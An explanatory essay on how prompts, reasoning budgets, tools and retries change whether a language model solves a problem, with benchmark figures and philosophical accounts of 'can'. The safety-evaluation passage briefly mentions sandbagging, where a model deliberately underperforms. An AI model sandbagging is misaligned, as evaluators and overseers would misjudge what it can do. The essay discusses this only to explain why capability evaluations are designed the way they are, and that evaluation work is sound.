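# Can you solve this? The right answer when a language model's success depends on prompting, reasoning, tools and attempts

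## What is asked when a language model is asked whether it can solve a problem?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Such models power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people use them to look things up, write software and do mathematics. Before giving a model a problem, a person may ask whether it can solve it. This question is about the model itself, and usually about an attempt it has not yet made. Whether the attempt would succeed depends partly on chance and partly on circumstances the question leaves out, such as how the request is worded, how much the model may write before it has to answer, what software it can use and how many tries it gets. For an easy problem, none of this matters much. For a problem near the edge of the model's abilities, both "yes" and "no" can be defended, and it takes some care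 to say what would make either answer right.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, describes this as a loop that runs once per token. The program usually picks the token by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. Suppose, with made-up figures, that after the words "so the remainder is" a model gives 60 per cent to "3", 25 per cent to "5" and the rest to other tokens. In a hundred runs from that point, about 25 will continue with "5". If the remainder is 3, those runs now contain a false statement, and the model computes every later token from text that includes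 it. Some runs recover and others don't, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the single most likely one. Even then, the same prompt often produces different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. A tiny difference is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the texts then differ from that token on.

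This matters less for a whole test than for a single item. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements, three times with the same prompt. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 per cent in every run, but all three runs yielded the same number of valid test cases for only 33 of the 43 requirements. Three runs are few, but the pattern is what one would expect, because luck on single items largely averages out over a test. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency when small models answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Each answer there is just one letter, so the variation can't be a matter of phrasing.

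For one problem in one fixed setting, the natural measure is the single-attempt success rate, written p, which is the share of independent attempts that are correct.

### Prompts, reasoning, tools and agents

The setting itself has several parts. The prompt is the input: the problem, plus whatever instructions, examples or hints come with it.

Chain of thought is written reasoning that the model produces before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by more than a hundred experts, notes that breaking a complex task into smaller steps in this way can improve a model's accuracy. This is probably because the sampling loop adds each step to the text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of having to produce the answer all at once. Models that do this by default are called reasoning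 models. According to OpenAI, their reasoning ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI's programming interface hides that text from the user.

The reasoning budget is the amount of such reasoning that a model has room for, and developers offer two ways to control it. One is a hard cap on the number of tokens. On OpenAI's service, a model may hit the cap while still reasoning, in which case the user pays for the work but receives no visible answer. A grader would mark that as a failure, although another thousand tokens might have made it a success. The other control is an effort setting, which runs on some OpenAI models from "none" up to "max". *Effort*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes that company's setting as a signal and not a strict budget, because even at low effort the model still reasons about hard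 problems, only less. For Claude Fable 5.2, the company advises keeping the top level mainly for measuring the model's ceiling. Anthropic thus distinguishes what the model does in ordinary use from the most it can do, and a person who names only "Claude Fable 5.2" has not specified which they mean.

A tool is software outside the model that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. Common tools are a search engine and a Python interpreter, which runs Python programs. The tool's output is added to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment, often until they finish or reach a limit such as a maximum number of rounds. An agent working on a number theory problem might write a short program to test a guess on the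 first thousand cases, find that the guess fails at case 41, and try something else. Without the interpreter, the same model would have to do that arithmetic in text or skip it.

The elicitation conditions of a test are the prompt, reasoning budget, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and rule for picking the final answer. Elicitation more generally means anything people do to get a trained model to perform well, including further training, and it can have large effects.

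### Who made the model, and what the model can do

Some questions about a model have the same answer under all conditions. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked sixteen models, among other questions, "Which company developed you?", and a grader could check each reply against the known developer. They remark that models do adequately when asked such things directly. Earlier, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported that seven of the 27 models it examined misidentified themselves. It cites Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed, in Chinese, to be a model of the Chinese company Baidu. That reply was plainly wrong, because Google made Gemini-Pro whatever language the model replies in and however much reasoning or however many attempts it is allowed.

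A capability self-fact, meaning a fact about what a particular model can do, is different because it depends on conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Li and colleagues count it as identity confusion when a model claims it can perform medical diagnosis but its developer never trained it for that. The claim may well be false, but the lack of specific training doesn't show that, because general-purpose models do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. To find out, someone would have to give the model cases to diagnose and decide what prompt, reasoning budget and access to medical references it gets.

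A model can learn its developer's name from training, but training is much less likely to have supplied the outcome of an attempt at a new problem. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) points out that a language model cannot run itself to see what it would do. It therefore has to predict whether a question will be hard for it.

That is right for a model that must reply at once, but less so for one with room to reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted models to estimate their chance of success on programming tasks before trying them. A reasoning model can work through an entire short task in its hidden chain of thought before giving an estimate, so they set the reasoning budget to zero. That setting determines whether "can you solve this?" is a request for a forecast or an indirect request to solve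 the problem and report back.

### Why a test of self-knowledge needs an answer key

An answer key, which many papers call the ground truth, is the answer that a test counts as correct. Without one, a "yes" can't be marked right or wrong, however confident and well worded it is. The key for the question about the developer comes from public record, but there is no key for a capability self-fact until somebody measures the capability.

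Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, made it in a simple way. They gave each model a hard exam question, took its answer, and then asked: "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" The model could reply only yes or no. The key was whether its own answer had been right, so the score over k questions is

(number of "yes" replies with a right answer + number of "no" replies with a wrong answer) / k.

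Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. If, when asked whether it can solve them, it says "yes" to 35 of those 40 and "no" to 20 of the 60 it got wrong, it scores 55 per cent. The answer key records whether the model was right in a single attempt under one group of settings (temperature zero for models without built-in reasoning, medium effort for reasoning models that allow it to be set). At maximum effort, the reasoning models might have solved some of the questions they got wrong, and a "no" to those questions would no longer have earned a point. Barkan and colleagues also based their key on the model's own performance, but they asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, and had the model attempt the task separately.

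A model's answer can match the key without showing self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behave in nine evaluations, from giving way under pushback to misusing tools, and asked the models to predict their own rates. They then asked the models to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general". With the exact test items in view, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24, where 1 would be perfect tracking and 0 none. The predictions about AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. In the evaluation of capability, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was particular to one model. A model that declines a problem may therefore be right because the problem looks hard, which an outsider could also see. A test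 of self-knowledge needs to compare the model's answer with both the key and what an outsider would have guessed.

### One problem, three success rates

The following example is invented, and its figures come from no experiment. A single model faces a single mathematics problem in three settings, with these single-attempt success rates:

| Setting | p | Correct answers expected in 1,000 attempts |
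|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 0.02 | 20 |
| The model may reason in writing first | 0.30 | 300 |
| The model may reason and use a Python tool | 0.70 | 700 |

Nothing about the trained model differs between the rows. Can it solve the problem?

One could say no, because the model fails 49 times in 50 when it answers at once, and so seems to be mostly guessing. One could also say yes, because it succeeds more often than not with Python, a common piece of software. Some might require a success rate above 0.70 before saying that anything "can" solve a problem, and others might object that in the last row the model and Python solve it together. Philosophical theories of ability bear on the choice between these answers, which the figures alone don't settle. The question can stay open for now, because people who ask it often want to know different things.

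A user deciding whether to delegate the problem now should look only at the row for the setting they have. Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of decision by offering models contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain from an attempt is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. For the invented problem, that is a loss of 96 cents when the model must answer at once, a loss of 40 cents with written reasoning, and a gain of 40 cents with Python as well. A user whose chat window has no Python tool should therefore decline, even if other users have one. But if a wrong answer does no harm and is easy to spot, even a 0.30 chance of success is worth a try.

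A researcher testing self-knowledge cares whether the model's statement is accurate, not whether the problem gets solved. Any of the three rows would serve, as long as the question and the key refer to the same one. If the prompt just says "can you solve this?" and the key comes from attempts without reasoning or tools, a model that replies "yes" counts as overconfident, though it may have fairly described its chances with Python. A key based on a single attempt also depends on chance. With written reasoning, it will be "no" seven times in ten and "yes" three times in ten, even though the model hasn't changed.

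A safety evaluator wants to know the most that the model could do. If the task were a step in a cyberattack instead of a mathematics problem, a skilled attacker would not stick to the default settings. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how its evaluators try to avoid underestimating a model. They write prompts that encourage it to plan or split up the task, connect it to a command line or the internet, generate several candidate answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. Such an evaluator would put little weight on the model's own "no", which could be a mistake or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The evaluator would also treat the 0.70 as the best rate found so far, which a better prompt or another tool might raise.

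## How much do prompts, reasoning, tools and retries change what a model solves?

In the invented example, the success rate on a single problem ranged from 0.02 to 0.70. Real tests also show differences that large. But most researchers try each task only once or a few times, which is rarely enough to measure its success rate, and report the share of tasks the model solved. A gain of ten percentage points can therefore mean that the model became slightly more reliable on many tasks or that it went from usually failing to usually succeeding on a few.

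### Prompts and answer formats

Changing only the instructions can raise a model's score a lot, though some of the gain has little to do with solving problems. In *ContraPrompt*, Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026) used a program to search for better instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, starting from a plain request to reason step by step. The improved prompt raised accuracy from 63 to 74 per cent on 98 questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and from 26 to 88 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The second gain probably came more from format than from reasoning, because the grader accepted only exact matches and some of the rules that such searches produced are just instructions to leave out phrases like "The answer is".

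Extra text in the prompt can also make a model solve fewer problems. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 23 school mathematics questions that a smaller model had got wrong. GPT-4o got 17 right without the smaller model's failed reasoning in the prompt, but only 9 with it.

A model can fail a test by giving correct answers in the wrong format. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,500 screenshots with instructions such as selecting a spreadsheet cell, and asked for the position of the target. The prompt specified pixels on a screen 1,024 wide and 768 high, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly replied on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1 per cent. Converting its replies to pixels raised the score to 78.1 per cent, close to those of the leading models. The low score is still valid, because an agent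 that clicked where the raw replies pointed would nearly always have missed, but a user could fix the problem with one line of code.

### The reasoning budget

Written reasoning became a standard technique after 2022, when researchers at Google showed that worked examples with the steps written out made large models much better at arithmetic word problems. Many current models reason by default, so recent experiments vary how much they do it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, ran agents on 161 office tasks, from simple scheduling to work across several services. Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted as solved only if all three runs passed. Sacco and colleagues varied the reasoning setting too, with one try per screenshot. The scores, in per cent, were:

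| Model | Test | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claw-Eval | – | 32.3 | 34.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claw-Eval | – | 57.8 | 61.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | PointerBench | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PointerBench | 67.5 | 77.3 | 77.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PointerBench | 68.7 | 66.9 | 72.2 | – |

Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, with nearly all of the gain between medium and high. GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points and was highest at medium. Gemini also made about twice as many tool calls per run at high as at low, so the setting changed more than the amount of reasoning. Because a task counted as solved only if all three runs passed, some of Gemini's gain may come from more consistently solving tasks it could already solve occasionally.

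On PointerBench, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 19 points from a little reasoning and only two more from a moderate amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with low reasoning than with none. Low reasoning corrected 22 of its wrong answers but made 49 of its correct answers wrong, a difference too large to attribute to chance. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens on each response. Medium reasoning could use only 1,024 of these, but low reasoning had no separate limit and may sometimes have left no room for an answer.

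*OpenRUA* (2026) reports that a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 62.5 per cent of robot-control runs at medium effort and 69.0 per cent at high effort. With 200 runs at each setting, the difference is 13 runs, which could be chance. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader comparison of agents by Kapoor and colleagues, in which higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and task set.

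### Tools

Tools can bring larger gains than any of these on problems that suit them. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 combinatorial problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, or recognising that no such colouring exists. Each model attempted the problems once without tools and once with a Python interpreter that included programs built for such searches, using up to eight rounds of tool use per problem. Tools raised the accuracy of six leading models by an average of 28 percentage points and moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from eleventh place to fourth.

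To see how much the number of rounds mattered, the researchers went back to the recorded runs and counted only the successes that came within the first one, two or four rounds. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| Model | No tools | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 19.5 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
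| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

The figures for one, two and four rounds are lower bounds, because the models were not told of any limit. The bound can be very low, as with GPT-5.5, which scores 19.5 per cent within one round but 66.9 per cent with no tools. If told it had only one round, it could have answered without using tools. Still, most of Sonnet's successes took several rounds of writing, running and correcting programs, while Llama 3.3 gained nothing after the second round.

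Tools and reasoning can partly replace each other. Sonnet had no reasoning budget in this test, and Pati and colleagues think the Python programs supplied the missing computation. Claude Opus 4.7 had a reasoning budget, but it hit the token limit in 128 of its 189 failures without tools, compared with only four failures with tools. So part of its apparent gain from Python came from hitting that limit less often.

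Some models did worse with tools. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 82.7 to 71.8 per cent. Results also depend on whether the tools work. When Ye and colleagues made 60 per cent of service calls fail or stall, Claude Opus 4.6 could still complete most tasks at least once in three runs, but the share it completed all three times fell from about 71 to 56.5 per cent. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of 100 programming problems, and the same code solved 99 after they installed numpy, a common Python library that the test machine lacked.

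### Retries

According to Yang and colleagues' summary, Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems with at least one correct answer keeps rising with more samples, while common methods for picking the correct answer stop improving. *FC-SWE* (2026) tested software agents on 500 tasks with up to eleven attempts at each. The base model needed five attempts to solve half the tasks and ten to solve 60 per cent. After further training with the paper's proposed method, it needed two attempts to solve half and four to solve 60 per cent.

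Rishav and colleagues measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from a failed first attempt when it could make up to two more. It recovered in about 37 per cent of cases on HotPotQA, where each question requires facts from several passages, 25 per cent on a test about data-protection rules, 24 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 20 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. They take this as evidence that some first failures don't reflect a lack of ability. That is probably right, but their software told the model that it had failed, and a user can only do that if they have some way of checking the answer. The hint helps a lot on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. Once one is ruled out, a random guess among the other three will be right a third of the time, which is more often than Haiku recovered.

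In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much that hint helps. They let six models submit repeated answers to the same task, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the smaller gain overstates the models' performance, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

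In ordinary use, somebody or something has to pick one answer from a model's attempts. Yang and colleagues had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 problems and then choose one themselves. Of the 500 submissions, 376 were correct. When the researchers instead chose among the same programs by running them on the examples in the problem statement, 453 were correct. At least one program was correct in 457 cases, so when the models chose for themselves, they failed to submit a correct program they had written in 81 cases. In most of these cases, the model failed to name a usable program at all rather than choosing a wrong one.

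### Total token budgets

Reasoning, tool use and retries all consume tokens, so evaluators often vary a single total token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at much larger ones. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points. Both gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath part of the study had only twelve tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added just 0.3 points.

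Two software benchmarks also gained little, 1.3 and 0.3 points, in their case because typical budgets already run to several million tokens. When AISI raised the budget on the same two benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance rose by about 25 per cent. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

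### Why "with enough effort" does not name a single condition

Effort takes several forms, and more of it can make results worse, so asking what a model can solve "with enough effort" does not avoid these complications.

How much each kind of effort helps depends on the model, even on the same tasks. More reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 52 points, GPT-5.5's by 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by two. Models also differ in how they use a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the older Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than their successors. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one unnamed model hit the token limit on about 81 per cent of its failed tasks in a cybersecurity test, though simulations suggested that a much larger budget would hardly have helped it.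 Another unnamed model usually gave up long before the limit, so raising it would have changed nothing.

More effort can also lower a model's score. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, rose from 79.0 to 92.5 per cent when it had five times the original token budget for retries, but fell to 82.0 per cent at ten times. Its earlier failures had accumulated in the prompt and interfered with later attempts. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stop every two steps to review its progress on app-based tasks, it solved 55 of 160, down from 78 without the reviews.

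"Enough effort" could coherently mean the best combination of settings (clean prompts for the retries, no reviews for DeepSeek, Python for Sonnet). But nobody can know the best combination in advance, and a search gives only the best one found so far.

### Problems whose outcome changes

For many problems, none of this matters. PointerBench allows a count, because Sacco and colleagues published how many answers changed when three models went from no reasoning to low reasoning. Together with the overall scores, this gives the following split of the 1,500 items:

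| Model | Right both times | Wrong both times | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 982 | 447 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 960 | 289 | 251 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 725 | 389 | 386 |

For Sonnet, the outcome is the same in both runs on 95 per cent of the items, so a test of self-knowledge could take its answer key from either run with little effect. For Luna, the choice of run would reverse the key on about a quarter of the items. Some of these changes are probably luck, since each setting had only one run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* illustrates the effect of luck with two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 especially hard problems. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same.

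A model that fails a problem in every test may still solve it under a condition that nobody has tried. Qwen3.6 Flash scored below 2 per cent on PointerBench both with and without reasoning but, like Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was using the wrong scale. Converting the scale raised its score with reasoning to 31.9 per cent.

Other failures persist over many more attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 made another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had not solved in any earlier run, and none produced a correct answer. Newer models have since solved most of FrontierMath, but "no" is a safe answer to all ten for GPT-5 in that set-up. "Yes" is just as safe for a spreadsheet cell that Sonnet finds with or without reasoning. The answer key is open to dispute only when the outcome changes between set-ups or attempts. Two researchers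 can then test the same model on the same problem, each record the result correctly, and disagree about whether its "yes" was right.

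## What does "can" mean when success depends on conditions?

Those two researchers disagree about what "can" means. Philosophers have argued over the word at least since David Hume, largely because of free will. Whether people deserve blame for what they did seems to depend on whether they could have done something else. Most of the resulting theories are about human beings, but they apply to language models with little change. They imply different answers to whether the model in the earlier invented example can solve its problem. Its success rate is 0.02 when it must answer at once, 0.30 when it is allowed to reason in writing, and 0.70 when it is also allowed to use Python.

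### General and specific abilities

Suppose Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair, watching a child drown in a lake. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, borrows this case from Whittle. Ben can swim, because he still has the skill, but he can't swim to the child. Philosophers say that he has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability, which is the ability to swim in his current situation. In 1956, J. L. Austin distinguished three uses of "can", which may mean that someone has the ability, the opportunity, or both.

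In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) distinguishes general abilities, which depend on features that stay with the agent through large changes of circumstance, from specific abilities, which depend on the facts of one situation. An agent can have a specific ability without the general one. In Jaster's example, a child who can't work most lighters happens to be holding a very easy one. She can light the firecracker in her hand, though she lacks the general ability to light firecrackers.

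A model without Python may, like Ben, have an ability that its circumstances prevent it from using. Or the model with Python may be like the child, whose success depends a lot on an unusually good lighter. To decide which comparison is right, we need an account of what an ability is, not just the distinction between general and specific abilities.

### Compatibility with the facts

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) explained how the same person both can and can't do something. He argued that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which ones. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allowed it, unlike an ape's. But he couldn't speak it once his lack of training was also counted. There is no contradiction as long as people stick to one set of facts. Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and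 'can' must and can mean*, developed a similar idea in formal semantics, defining "can" through compatibility and "must" through logical consequence.

The details are still in dispute. In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, Garrett (2026) objects that Lewis's example fails because speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. A defender of Lewis could reply that the context also supplies facts about how people acquire languages.

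The view explains why "yes" and "no" can both be right, but it requires very little for a "yes". In the standard version, a person can do something if they do it in at least one of the possible situations that fit the relevant facts. Even when the model must answer at once, it solves the invented problem 20 times in 1,000, so success is compatible with all the facts about that setting. The answer is therefore "yes" in all three settings. It can be "no" only if the relevant facts include the outcome of the random draws, and then the model can do only what it actually does.

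Santorio gives a similar counterexample in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. Susie, who is bad at darts, announces that she is able to hit the bull's eye on this throw. That sounds false, but "you're not able to" also sounds wrong, because she might hit it by luck. Santorio proposes that such claims presuppose a causal connection. An expert's intention to throw is enough to cause a hit, barring a gust of wind or a push, but Susie's is not. When a hit is possible but this connection is missing, the claim that she is able to hit the bull's eye is neither true nor false. The analysis does not require an agent, and Santorio also applies it to steel that is able to withstand a certain pressure.

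When a model's success rate is 0.30, the outcome depends on the draws as well as on the model, so Santorio's account explains why neither "I can" nor "I can't" sounds quite right. If the account is applied strictly, neither answer sounds quite right at 0.70 either. That may be good semantics, but whoever scores a test of self-knowledge has to mark one of the answers as correct.

### Success if one tried

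Another tradition is the conditional analysis. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that people can do something if and only if they would do it if they chose to. As Kittle recounts, critics soon pointed out that people sometimes fail at things they choose to do and are able to do. Austin discussed many counterexamples of this kind. Later versions replaced "chose" with "tried", which avoids some problems but not this one. Lewis observed that some tasks take luck as well as ability, so someone who tries and fails through bad luck hasn't lost the ability.

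Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection in 1968, that the conditional analysis attributes abilities to people who seem to lack them. Larry, for example, has a pathological aversion to red sweets and is unable even to try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed, since the bowl is right in front of him. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, but it seems that he can't. Jaster makes the same point with a coma patient, who would raise her arm if she intended to. One reply, from Roderick Chisholm, adds a second condition, that nothing makes it impossible for the person to try.

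Lehrer's objection matters for models trained to refuse certain requests, but for the invented problem, failure despite trying is the bigger difficulty. With random sampling, there is no single thing the model would do if it tried. If "would succeed" means that it would succeed every time, the answer is "no" in all three settings, including the one where it succeeds 700 times in 1,000. If it means "might well succeed", we have to specify how likely success must be.

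### A high enough share of successes

On Jaster's "success view", an agent has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The context determines which situations are relevant and how high the proportion must be. Jaster distinguishes this proportion, the "modal success rate", from the agent's track record, which covers only actual attempts and is evidence for the rate.

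The coma patient is no longer a problem, because she is in a coma in all the relevant situations. I is therefore zero, there is no proportion, and she lacks the ability.

Some performances are also better than others, so Jaster sketches a weighted version, SR = (m × R) + (n × A). R measures how reliably the agent succeeds, A measures how well she performs, and the weights m and n depend on what people care about. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, n can be zero, but it might not be for a proof, because some correct proofs are clearer than others.

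This account fits language models well, because experimenters can repeat an attempt under the same conditions as often as they like, and can hardly ever do that with people. If the relevant situations all belong to one setting, the modal success rate is simply the single-attempt success rate p, and a thousand recorded attempts are the track record. With a threshold of one half, the verdicts are "no" when the model must answer at once, "no" with written reasoning, and "yes" with Python. (How high the threshold should be is a separate question.)

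The relevant situations may also span several settings. Suppose a company offers written reasoning in all its chats but Python in only one in ten. If the model's success rate is 0.30 without Python and 0.70 with it, its rate across all the chats is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. That average is useful to the company, but the rate for any one chat is either 0.30 or 0.70.

### An account for machine learning models

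Jaster's definition relies on intentions, and it is controversial whether language models have any. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis so that it doesn't rely on intentions.

They begin with how researchers test a capability, which requires choosing a set of queries and a criterion of success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query might be the pair (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. A "prompting strategy" turns the query into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?". They call the prompting strategy, the sampling method and the rest of the set-up the "background conditions", which correspond closely to the elicitation conditions in earlier sections.

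They want an account of capabilities to reflect three things, one of which is reliability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the input. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but hardly anyone would say it can prove theorems.

Another distinction is between competence and performance. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose that ability when bad lighting makes them get one wrong. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another had the capability both times.

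They call the last of these non-coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised the labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. Both have counterparts in machine learning. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one statement follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the two share. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions.

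Harding and Sharadin think most researchers already use a definition they call "orthodox": a model can do something if and only if there are some background conditions in which it does so reliably across queries. This definition requires reliability and allows for failures under other conditions, but it doesn't exclude coincidental success. Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model will output the correct sum without doing any addition.

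Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do something if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing that thing. When the output is best explained this way, they say that the model "tries", without implying that it has a will.

### Testing whether a model is trying to add

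One proposed way to find out whether a model is trying is to change the input and watch the output. The output should change if the new input matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

When a model replies "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", two checks can help show whether it is adding. If 23 is changed to 24, the model should give a different answer. If the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", it should still reply "57". A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check, because it also replies "57" to 24 + 34. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might reply "57" to the original question by luck, but it would probably give a different number for the reworded question and so fail the second check.

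Harding and Sharadin turn this into a protocol:

1. Decide how to measure the capability, and generate many queries.
2. Run the queries under several different sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test chosen in advance, such as the one above, to check whether the model was trying, and throw away the outputs where it wasn't.
4. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it has the capability. If there is none, it doesn't.

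They warn that the result means little if step 3 leaves only a narrow range of queries. They also admit that the test can't distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, and that in translation there may be no irrelevant change to make, because nearly any change to the input matters to the task. Different explanations can fit the same behaviour, so researchers may sometimes have to look at the computations inside the model.

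For the invented problem, one good setting is enough to say the model can solve it, provided 0.70 counts as reliable. Its failures without Python don't count against it. A user without Python would then hear "yes" but see the model fail seven times in ten. Harding and Sharadin address this by distinguishing a general capability from a "deployment-specific" one, for which the tester varies only what the user could vary. For a user without Python, the best available rate is 0.30.

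The definition requires reliability across queries, which leaves a gap when it is applied to a single problem with only one query. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling procedure, including the random seed that fixes the draws, among the background conditions. A tester could therefore search for a seed that produces a correct answer, hold it fixed, and report that the model reliably succeeds because it succeeds on the only query. By that standard, the model can solve the problem even when it must answer at once, and so can UNIFORM.

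One remedy is to require the model to succeed over many independently sampled attempts at the problem. Another is to ask whether it can solve problems of that kind. These are different questions, because a model might solve nine in ten similar problems and never solve this one. Someone who asks "can you solve this?" usually wants to know about this particular problem.

The test for trying needs a similar correction. If a model finds the right answer in 30 per cent of attempts, its answer will often change after a harmless rewording because of random sampling, even if the rewording had no effect. A tester should therefore run both wordings many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

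### Where the model ends

Whether the model or its circumstances explain a success depends partly on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it with its architecture and its parameters, often called weights, which are the numbers set by training. On this definition, the model only scores the possible next tokens. Everything else is a background condition, including the sampling method, any hidden instructions from the developer, filters that block unwanted outputs, and software that runs the model's code.

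Harding and Sharadin regard this choice as largely a convention. They suggest treating part of the set-up as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations of that model, and as a condition if testers vary it. They also think a complicated program that chains together many calls to a language model can appropriately be called a new model.

They also treat a model as a new one after further training. If a little extra training makes it succeed, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability, although strictly speaking a different model succeeded.

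Under the rule, whether "you" in "can you solve this?" refers to the weights or to the whole system with its tools depends on who is testing. The table of three success rates treats reasoning and Python as things that vary, so it describes one model in three conditions. For a company that always runs the model with Python, Python is part of the product, and the only relevant rate is 0.70. Both readings are legitimate, but they can lead to opposite answer keys.

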